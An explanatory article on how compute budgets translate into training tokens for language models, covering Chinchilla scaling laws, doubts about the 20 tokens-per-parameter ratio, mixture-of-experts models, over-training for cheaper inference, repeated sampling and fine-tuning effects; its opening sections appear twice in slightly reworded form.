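# How Over-Training and Mixture-of-Experts Models Raise the Demand for Training Data

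## How many training tokens does a given amount of compute call for?

A large language model learns to predict each token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software called a tokenizer divides the text into them. In Llama 3, a model family from Meta, a token covers about four characters of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During training, an optimisation procedure improves the predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, which are numbers stored inside it. The largest models now train on trillions of tokens. The supply of human-written text is limited, and forecasting when it will run short requires a way to convert the size of a planned training run into a number of tokens.

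The usual conversion from compute to training tokens comes from experiments on one kind of model trained in one particular way. Developers now commonly train small models on more tokens than this conversion gives, because small models cost less to run afterwards. They also commonly build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Both practices increase the number of tokens that a given amount of compute processes, and the increase can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

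### What one token costs

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOPs in a training run. N is the number of parameters used to process each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction. The backward pass then works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. It costs about twice as much, because the procedure must trace the error back through every layer and also compute an adjustment for every parameter. That adds 4 FLOPs, for a total of 6 per parameter per token:

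C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, brought this estimate into common use. It leaves out the computation that compares tokens with one another in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text that the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues showed that the omitted part is small when the model's internal width exceeds a twelfth of that length. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384, which is 24 times that threshold for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the estimate with a full count of operations for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

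Rearranging C = 6ND gives D = C/(6N), where D is the number of training tokens, C is compute in FLOPs, and N is the number of parameters used for each token. Halving N therefore doubles the number of tokens the same compute can process.

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so N is its total number of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, or sparse model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of them. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, its active parameters are those used for a single token, and its sparsity is the share of parameters that token doesn't use. Unused experts add no computation, so N in the formula means active parameters. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, therefore write the training budget of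 a sparse model as six times active parameters times tokens. A sparse model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters can train on about as many tokens per FLOP as a dense model with 10 billion parameters.

### Finding the best split

Under the formula, the same compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Researchers choose between these options by comparing the models' loss on test text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. For a fixed C, the compute-optimal split between model size and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss.

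Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 dense models to find it, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with what people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

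DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the law's five constants. With those values, Gopher's penalty for size is 0.05 and its penalty for data is 0.13. Chinchilla's are both close to 0.08. Gopher had too little text for its size, and moving compute from parameters to tokens lowered the sum of the two penalties. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

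At fixed compute, making the model 1% bigger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The split is optimal when the resulting drop in the model-size penalty equals the rise in the data penalty, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant.

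A second method, the isoFLOP ("equal FLOPs") experiment, does not need the formula. Researchers fix a compute budget, train models of different sizes on as many tokens as the budget allows, and plot final loss against model size. The points form a valley because loss is higher for models that are too small or trained on too few tokens. They then fit a parabola, whose lowest point gives the best model size for that budget. Repeating this at several budgets gives a series of best sizes, and a straight line through them on logarithmic axes extends the result to untested budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOPs and found that the best model size grows as C^0.49 and the best token count as C^0.51.

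Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that data should grow only as C^0.27, so a tenfold budget called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, which should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for all run lengths, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the run and found that the best token count was 20.2 billion for a model of 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these results.

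### How firm is the 20?

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less firm than its popularity suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate it, and the third, a direct fit of the scaling law to all their runs, disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, calculated that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had been trained on 20. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the paper and refitted the law. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods, but for runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more it is consistent with anything between 4 and 40.

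Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. They refitted the law using three ways of counting parameters and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The discrepancy therefore makes little difference to the result from DeepMind's experiments, but whether other data and training recipes give the same ratio remains open.

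Meta's experiments for Llama 3 gave a ratio higher than 20 tokens per parameter. The team ran isoFLOP experiments at budgets up to 10²² FLOPs and extrapolated the fitted trend to 3.8×10²⁵, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Much of the gap from 20 comes from the extrapolation. The fitted token count grows a little faster than the square root of compute, so the ratio rises with the budget, and at 10²², the largest budget Meta measured, the fitted ratio is only in the twenties. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) refitted Meta's published points in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. The loss curves at fixed compute are not true parabolas, and Meta's samples for several of them were not centred on the minimum, so the parabola method put the best token count about 60% above the value from fitting the scaling law directly. Fewer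 tokens at the same compute also means a larger model, so the ratio falls by a factor of 1.6 squared, from 41 to about 16. I would not put much weight on 16 itself, but the refit removes most of the case for 40.

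## How many training tokens does a given amount of compute call for?

A large language model trains on text that software called a tokenizer has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama 3, a model family from Meta, a token covers about four characters of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During training, a model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers stored inside it, to improve the predictions. The largest models now train on trillions of tokens. People have written a limited amount of text, so forecasting when it will run short requires a way to convert the size of a planned training run into a number of tokens.

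The usual conversion from compute to training tokens comes from experiments on one kind of model trained with one method. Developers depart from it in two common practices. They train small models for longer than the experiments recommend, because small models cost less to run afterwards, and they build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Both practices increase the number of tokens processed with a given amount of compute, by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

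### What one token costs

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOPs in a training run. N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction. The backward pass then works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. It costs about twice as much, because the procedure must trace the error back through every layer and also compute an adjustment for every parameter. That adds 4 FLOPs, for a total of 6 per parameter per token:

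C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out this estimate. It leaves out the computation that attention layers use to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The omitted part is small when the model's internal width exceeds a twelfth of that length. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384, which is 24 times this threshold for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the estimate against a fuller count of operations for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

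Rearranging gives D = C/(6N), so one FLOP is enough for 1/(6N) training tokens. Halving the number of parameters used for each token doubles the number of tokens a model can be trained on with the same compute.

In a dense model, every token uses every parameter, so N is the size of the model. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, or sparse model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of them. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, its active parameters are those that one token passes through, and its sparsity is the share that a token leaves unused. Idle experts do no arithmetic, so N in the formula means active parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) accordingly writes the training budget of a sparse model as six times active parameters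 times tokens. A sparse model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters processes about as many tokens per FLOP as a dense model with 10 billion parameters.

### Finding the best split

Under the formula, a fixed compute budget C can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Researchers choose between these options by comparing the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. The compute-optimal split between model size and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed C.

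Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 dense models to find it, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with what people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their findings:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

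DeepMind's own models illustrate the two penalties. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the law's five constants. With those values, Gopher's penalty is 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data, while Chinchilla's is about 0.08 for each. Gopher had too little text for its size, so moving compute from parameters to tokens lowered the sum of the two penalties. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, with 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

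Making the model 1% bigger at fixed compute means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, the gain from the bigger model just offsets the harm from the fewer tokens, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant.

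A second method, the isoFLOP (equal-FLOP) experiment, does not need the formula. Researchers fix a compute budget, train models of different sizes on as many tokens as the budget allows, and plot final loss against model size. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models have too few parameters and larger ones are trained on too few tokens. Researchers estimate this best size by fitting a parabola to the points. They repeat the process at several budgets, then fit a straight line to the best sizes on logarithmic axes and extend it to untested budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOPs and found that the best model size grows as C^0.49 and the best token count as C^0.51.

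Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that data should grow only as C^0.27, so that ten times more compute would call for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, which should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all run lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. With the schedule matched to the length of each run, Hoffmann's team estimated the best token count at 20.2 billion for a model of 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

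### How firm is the 20?

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than its popularity suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and the third, a direct fit of the scaling law to all their runs, disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, calculated that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. They recovered about 240 of the original data points from a figure in the paper, fitted the law again, and found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods, but for runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40.

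Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ from those implied by its model descriptions by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the law under three ways of counting parameters and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The discrepancy therefore matters little for interpreting DeepMind's experiments, but the refits don't show whether other data and training recipes would give the same ratio.

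Meta's experiments for Llama 3 gave a higher ratio than 20. The team ran isoFLOP experiments at budgets up to 10²² FLOPs and extrapolated to 3.8×10²⁵, where the fitted line gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Much of the difference from 20 comes from the extrapolation. The fitted token count grows slightly faster than the square root of compute, so the ratio rises with the budget, and at 10²² FLOPs, the largest budget Meta measured, the line gives a ratio only in the twenties. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) later refitted Meta's published points in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. Some of the loss curves were too flat, or their model sizes too far to one side, for a parabola to locate the minimum reliably, and the parabola method put the best token count about 60% above the value from a direct fit of the scaling law. Because fewer tokens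 at the same compute also means a larger model, the ratio falls by the square of 1.6, from 41 to about 16. That figure depends on the same long extrapolation, but it removes most of the support for a ratio of 40.

Other experiments have found ratios below 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text, with no clear trend as compute grows. Ludziejewski and colleagues, who mainly studied sparse models, also give compute-optimal sizes for dense ones: 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens at 10²⁰ FLOPs (a ratio of 5.7), 5.7 billion and 29.3 billion at 10²¹ (5.1), and 18.8 billion and 88.6 billion at 10²² (4.7). The last is an extrapolation, since their largest runs had 2.7 billion active parameters, but even the highest of the three ratios is less than a third of Chinchilla's.

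Some of this spread reflects real differences in data and tokenizers. Besiroglu and colleagues point to a 2024 study by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that better data lower the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the optimal number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant, while the optimal number of tokens depends on how much text each token holds. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Based on that finding, switching from Llama 2's tokenizer to Llama 3's would by itself lower an optimal ratio of 20 to about 16 for the same amount of text.

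The remaining differences arise because the optimal ratio is hard to measure. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents in the law are one third. If so, the optimal ratio is the cube of B/A, and overestimating B/A by 26% doubles it. The choice of formula also matters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fitted a law with an extra term for batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model. The resulting optimal model sizes agreed with those from the Chinchilla form only over a narrow range of compute, and the paper concludes that the new law is not the best tool for this purpose. Results also depend on which training runs are used. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested whether 24 published experimental designs covered enough different ratios, and 13 failed.

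Training on somewhat too many or too few tokens wastes little compute. Meta's team observed that the loss curves flatten around their minimum as compute grows, and Czech and colleagues estimate that the 60% excess in tokens wasted only 6.5% of the Llama 3 compute budget. The flatness also makes the minimum hard to locate. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable reference point for dense models, though the best ratio could be up to twice that or perhaps as little as a quarter of it.

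### Why the square root matters

Let r stand for tokens per active parameter, so that D = rN. Putting N = D/r into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, and therefore

D = √(rC/6)

At fixed compute, raising r, the number of tokens per parameter, by a factor of k multiplies the tokens by only the square root of k, because the number of parameters must fall by that same factor of √k. The figures below are for 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 2.6 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model.

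| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 10 | 1.3 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 40 | 650 billion | 26 trillion |
| 200 | 290 billion | 58 trillion |

At fixed compute, raising the ratio tenfold, from 20 to 200, raises the number of tokens 3.2-fold, because tokens grow with the square root of the ratio. A model trained at ten times the Chinchilla ratio does use ten times as many tokens as a dense model of the same active size trained at the Chinchilla ratio, but the dense model would have used a tenth of the compute. The square root also reduces the effect of the uncertainty about the 20. Besiroglu's range of 4 to 40 covers a factor of ten in the ratio, but at 10²⁶ FLOPs it means between 8 and 26 trillion tokens.

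### Equal compute and equal loss

The comparisons above hold compute fixed, which is right for a developer who has a set number of chips for a set number of months and will use them all whatever the model's design. A developer who wants a model of a certain quality needs to know instead how many tokens each design takes to reach the same loss.

Comparing models at equal compute and at equal loss can give very different answers, because some designs are more efficient. Suppose a sparse model has a compute multiplier of m, meaning it needs m times less compute than a compute-optimal dense model to reach the same loss. If its optimal ratio is k times higher and roughly constant over the range in question, it uses √k times as many tokens at equal compute but √(k/m) times as many at equal loss. As an invented example, let k = 4 and m = 3, and suppose the dense model uses 10²⁶ FLOPs and 18 trillion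 tokens. The sparse model would train on 37 trillion tokens with the same compute. To match the dense model's loss, it would need a third of the compute and 21 trillion tokens. If m were 4, both models would need the same number of tokens at equal loss.

An over-trained dense model, by contrast, needs more compute than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss, so m is below one. The increase in tokens is therefore larger at equal loss than at equal compute.

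## Why train a small model past its compute-optimal point, and what does it cost in data?

The compute-optimal split ignores the compute needed to run a model after training. Each token in a user's request and in the reply needs a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, so a widely used model can consume more compute in service than it did in training. A smaller model uses less compute per token, and a developer can often bring it up to the quality of a larger one by training it on more text than the compute-optimal amount. Researchers call this over-training. The name is misleading because the model's predictions keep improving, though with less improvement per unit of training compute.

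### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put both costs into one sum. Let D_inf be the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. For a chosen loss, the developer picks the model size N and the training tokens D that minimise

6ND + 2N·D_inf

The first term is training compute and the second is serving compute. An extra parameter adds 6D + 2D_inf to the total, an amount that grows with use, while an extra training token adds 6N regardless of use. Heavy use therefore favours a smaller model trained on more tokens.

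Under the Chinchilla law, the total is lowest when

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/3D)

With no users, the bracket equals 1 and the condition is the compute-optimal one. For a model that will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, the bracket equals 2. As D_inf grows, the penalty for small size on the left must grow relative to the penalty for too little data on the right, so N falls and D rises. The condition has no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically. Their results for a model as good as a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model are as follows.

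| Tokens served | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 52 | – |
| 5 trillion | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 199 | 16% |
| 10 trillion | 13.6 billion | 4.43 trillion | 326 | 28% |

When the model serves 10 trillion tokens, training compute rises from 2.8×10²³ to 3.6×10²³ FLOPs, while serving compute falls from 6.0×10²³ to 2.7×10²³. The best choice changes little under light use. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model while serving 100 billion tokens, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times the data.

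The table starts at 52 tokens per parameter instead of 20 because Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's published constants, which Epoch AI's refit later corrected. The absolute token counts are therefore probably too high, but the relative changes are more dependable.

Counting FLOPs understates the incentive to over-train. Chips run at around half their peak speed in training but can fall to about 1% of it when generating text, because a model produces one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues repeated the calculation in dollars, assuming 50% utilisation for training and prompt processing and 1% for generation. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 5 trillion tokens, the cheapest option was an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 12.1 trillion tokens. That is nearly eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, and it cut the lifetime cost by 58%. To match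 the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, the cheapest option was a 21.5-billion-parameter model trained on 27 trillion tokens.

The 1% figure is at the low end. A provider that processes many requests together uses its chips more efficiently, so its best model would be larger and need less training text. The calculation also does not include the price of training data. Sardana and colleagues state that they assume enough data is available.

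Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, object that nobody can measure a model's lifetime use before training it, and that parameter count is a poor guide to speed. Models of the same size can differ by a factor of 3.5 in response time because layers run one after another, which makes a deep, narrow model slower than a shallow, wide one. In their tests, MiniCPM-1B took longer to respond than Qwen2.5-14B. They made a model of about 1 billion parameters 1.8 times faster, without losing accuracy, by making it wider and shallower. Developers can therefore get some of the savings they seek from over-training by changing the model's shape, which requires no extra training data.

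Bian and colleagues add that developers often choose a model's size to fit the memory of the device it will run on. With the size fixed, the developer trains for as long as the available text and compute allow. The incentive to over-train is then at least as strong, even without a forecast of how much the model will be used.

### How much more text does a smaller model need?

A simplified version of the Chinchilla law shows how steeply data demand rises as a model shrinks. It sets both exponents to 0.35, which makes the penalties for size and data equal at the compute-optimal point. The resulting numbers are illustrative, not measured.

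If each penalty is 1, the total is 2. Halving the model multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.35, which is 1.275. To keep the total at 2, the data penalty has to fall to 0.725, which takes 0.725^(−1/0.35), or 2.5, times as many tokens. Half the parameters and 2.5 times the tokens make 1.25 times the training compute. The same steps give the other rows below. The last column applies the condition of Sardana and colleagues, counted in FLOPs, to show how much use would make each size the one that needs the least total compute.

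| Model size relative to compute-optimal | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter, if the optimum is 20 | Tokens served, as a multiple of compute-optimal training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1.4× | 1.03× | 37 | 1× |
| Half | 2.5× | 1.25× | 100 | 6× |
| A third | 6.1× | 2.0× | 370 | 32× |
| A quarter | 16× | 4.1× | 1,300 | 160× |

Removing a quarter of a compute-optimal model's parameters adds only about 3% to training compute but requires 38% more text. Halving the model saves compute overall once users have sent and received more than about 1.5 times as many tokens as the compute-optimal model would have trained on. The amount of text needed rises quickly with further cuts. A model a third of the compute-optimal size needs six times as much text, and one a quarter of the size needs sixteen times as much.

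More text can only shrink the data penalty towards zero, so there is a limit to how small the model can be. At about a seventh of the compute-optimal size, the size penalty alone reaches 2, and no amount of text is enough for a model smaller than that.

For a model 45% of the size of the one it replaces, the simplified law gives 3.0 times the data, close to the 2.84 times that Sardana and colleagues calculated above for their 13.6-billion-parameter model. The difference comes from DeepMind's slightly different constants.

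These comparisons hold loss equal. At equal compute, a model half the size trains on twice as many tokens and ends with a somewhat higher loss. Matching the larger model's loss takes the remaining 25%.

### Does the law hold that far from the optimum?

DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla law almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations. Sardana and colleagues tested the law with 47 training runs on models from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and no repeated text. The ratio reached 10,000 only for the smallest model. It reached 1,000 for the next size up and 500 for the 2.5-billion-parameter model, and the largest model had a single run, at 20.

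Loss kept falling at every ratio tested, and average scores on a large set of benchmarks rose as it fell. The team took this as evidence against Harm de Vries's 2023 suggestion that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's performance. Under the simplified law, a model at 30% of that size can also match it, with 8 times the tokens and 2.5 times the compute.

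However, the runs do not rule out the limit. Under the Chinchilla law, loss also keeps falling as tokens increase, by smaller and smaller amounts, towards a floor set by the model's size. The position of the limit also depends heavily on the law's constants. It is about 1/10 of the compute-optimal size with DeepMind's published values, and about 1/22 with the values that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their own runs.

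Those fits showed that the standard method exaggerates the benefit of extra text. The team fitted the law first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to progressively wider sets. The estimated loss floor, E, rose from 0.17 to 1.45 as the team added longer runs. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the narrow fit implies that going from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.5, while the fit to all runs implies about 0.3. If the fit to all runs is closer to the truth, a small model needs more text to match a larger one than the narrow fit suggests. Neither set of constants is very reliable, because there were only 47 runs and none of the curves matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model.

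Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, reached a more encouraging result over a narrower range. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that the two exponents are equal and rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

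L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

Here η is half the common exponent, and a and b are constants. At every fixed ratio, the part of the loss above E falls with compute at the same rate, and over-training only raises the starting level. The formula gives parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and the measured losses followed them.

To test the formula, the team fitted it to five small models and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That model was trained on 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the ratio of 20 that Gadre and colleagues took as optimal, and used 300 times as much compute as the five small models combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss. A second formula, which took about 11 times as much compute to fit, predicted the model's average error on 17 benchmarks to within 3.6%. Using a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the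 team found that predictions for single benchmarks were much less accurate.

Gadre's formula also gives the extra compute that over-training requires. If a model's ratio of tokens to parameters is x times the optimum, reaching a given loss takes ((x^η + x^−η)/2)^(1/η) times the optimal compute. With an exponent of 0.35, η is 0.175, so over-training by a factor of 10 takes 1.6 times the optimal compute, and over-training by a factor of 32 takes 2.7 times.

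The experiment's five small models included one with 11 million parameters trained at 320 tokens per parameter, which helps to reconcile the experiment with the findings of Sardana and colleagues. When Bian and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form only to models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, its predictions for over-trained models were worse than guessing the average loss. After they added models with 80 million parameters trained at 160 tokens per parameter, the fit explained 99% of the variation. The loss of an over-trained model is predictable up to several hundred tokens per parameter, provided that the fit includes over-trained runs, so a law fitted only near the optimum is a poor guide to how much text a small model needs.

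### Drawing many answers from a small model

The cost of use also multiplies when a system generates several answers to the same question. This helps where something can check the answers, as tests can for computer code. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p in one attempt has

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

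With a fixed compute budget per question, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Suppose the larger model makes one attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while the smaller model makes two attempts, each with a 7% chance of success. The smaller model finds at least one correct answer 13.5% of the time, so it is the better choice.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how a developer should train a model for this kind of use. They chose N, D and the number of attempts, k, together under two compute limits, 6ND for training and 2Nk for answering. This makes k equal to the answering budget divided by 2N. They compared models at equal training compute, whereas Sardana and colleagues held the loss fixed.

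The team modelled performance in two ways. The first adds a term for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average negative logarithm of pass@k, and G and γ are fitted constants. The second method predicts pass@k itself. Roberts and colleagues described the spread of success rates across questions with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and made its shape depend on the loss that the Chinchilla law predicts. They needed the spread because average accuracy alone doesn't determine pass@k. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@k stays at 50% however many attempts it gets.

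They fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Of these models, 85 came from an earlier study, and the team trained the other 21 at high ratios. They tested the models on four existing benchmarks and four sets of 1,000 simple questions written by language models. When fitted to only the 85 older models, the first method predicted the over-trained models' performance with a relative error of 2.8%, and the second with 8.4%. Both somewhat overestimated performance.

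The next comparison was between the best of the new over-trained models and the best model by the ordinary Chinchilla criterion. The training budget was 2.56×10¹⁹ FLOPs and the answering budget was 2×10⁹. The figures are pass@k, with model sizes in brackets.

| Task | Best over-trained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
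| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Commonsense causes | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
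| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The over-trained model did better on all eight tasks. It had 37 million parameters, and its answering budget allowed 27 attempts, compared with about two for the 455-million-parameter model. By C = 6ND, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, while the larger one trained on 9.4 billion, or 21 per parameter. The smaller model thus used 12 times as much text for the same training compute.

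Roberts and colleagues then extrapolated to a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, with an answering budget equal to one forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model. Under both methods, the best model was still much smaller and more heavily over-trained than under the Chinchilla law, and the second method gave the more extreme ratios. The training budget is almost 400,000 times larger than the largest they measured, so the exact ratios at that scale are guesswork.

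The direction of the result is more credible than its size. All the models were small, and several of the accuracies are so low that a fivefold advantage amounts to one percentage point. The team trained every size with the same learning rate, which may have held the larger models back. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but in practice a system benefits only if it can tell which one that is. When checking is unreliable, extra attempts help less, and so does the extra training that makes a small model good enough to benefit from them.

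### Are over-trained models harder to adapt?

Developers usually change a model after its main training, known as pre-training. They fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. Many also quantise it, storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. If over-training made models easily damaged by these changes, that would limit the useful number of tokens per parameter, and therefore the demand for text.

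Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported such a ceiling in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took copies of the openly released model OLMo-1B from different points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, later copies were always better. After fine-tuning on one common dataset, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of reasoning questions. Its overall performance was at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

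The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. The team saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model reached only about 430 tokens per parameter, so it is unclear whether larger models avoid the decline or the test stopped too early to show it.

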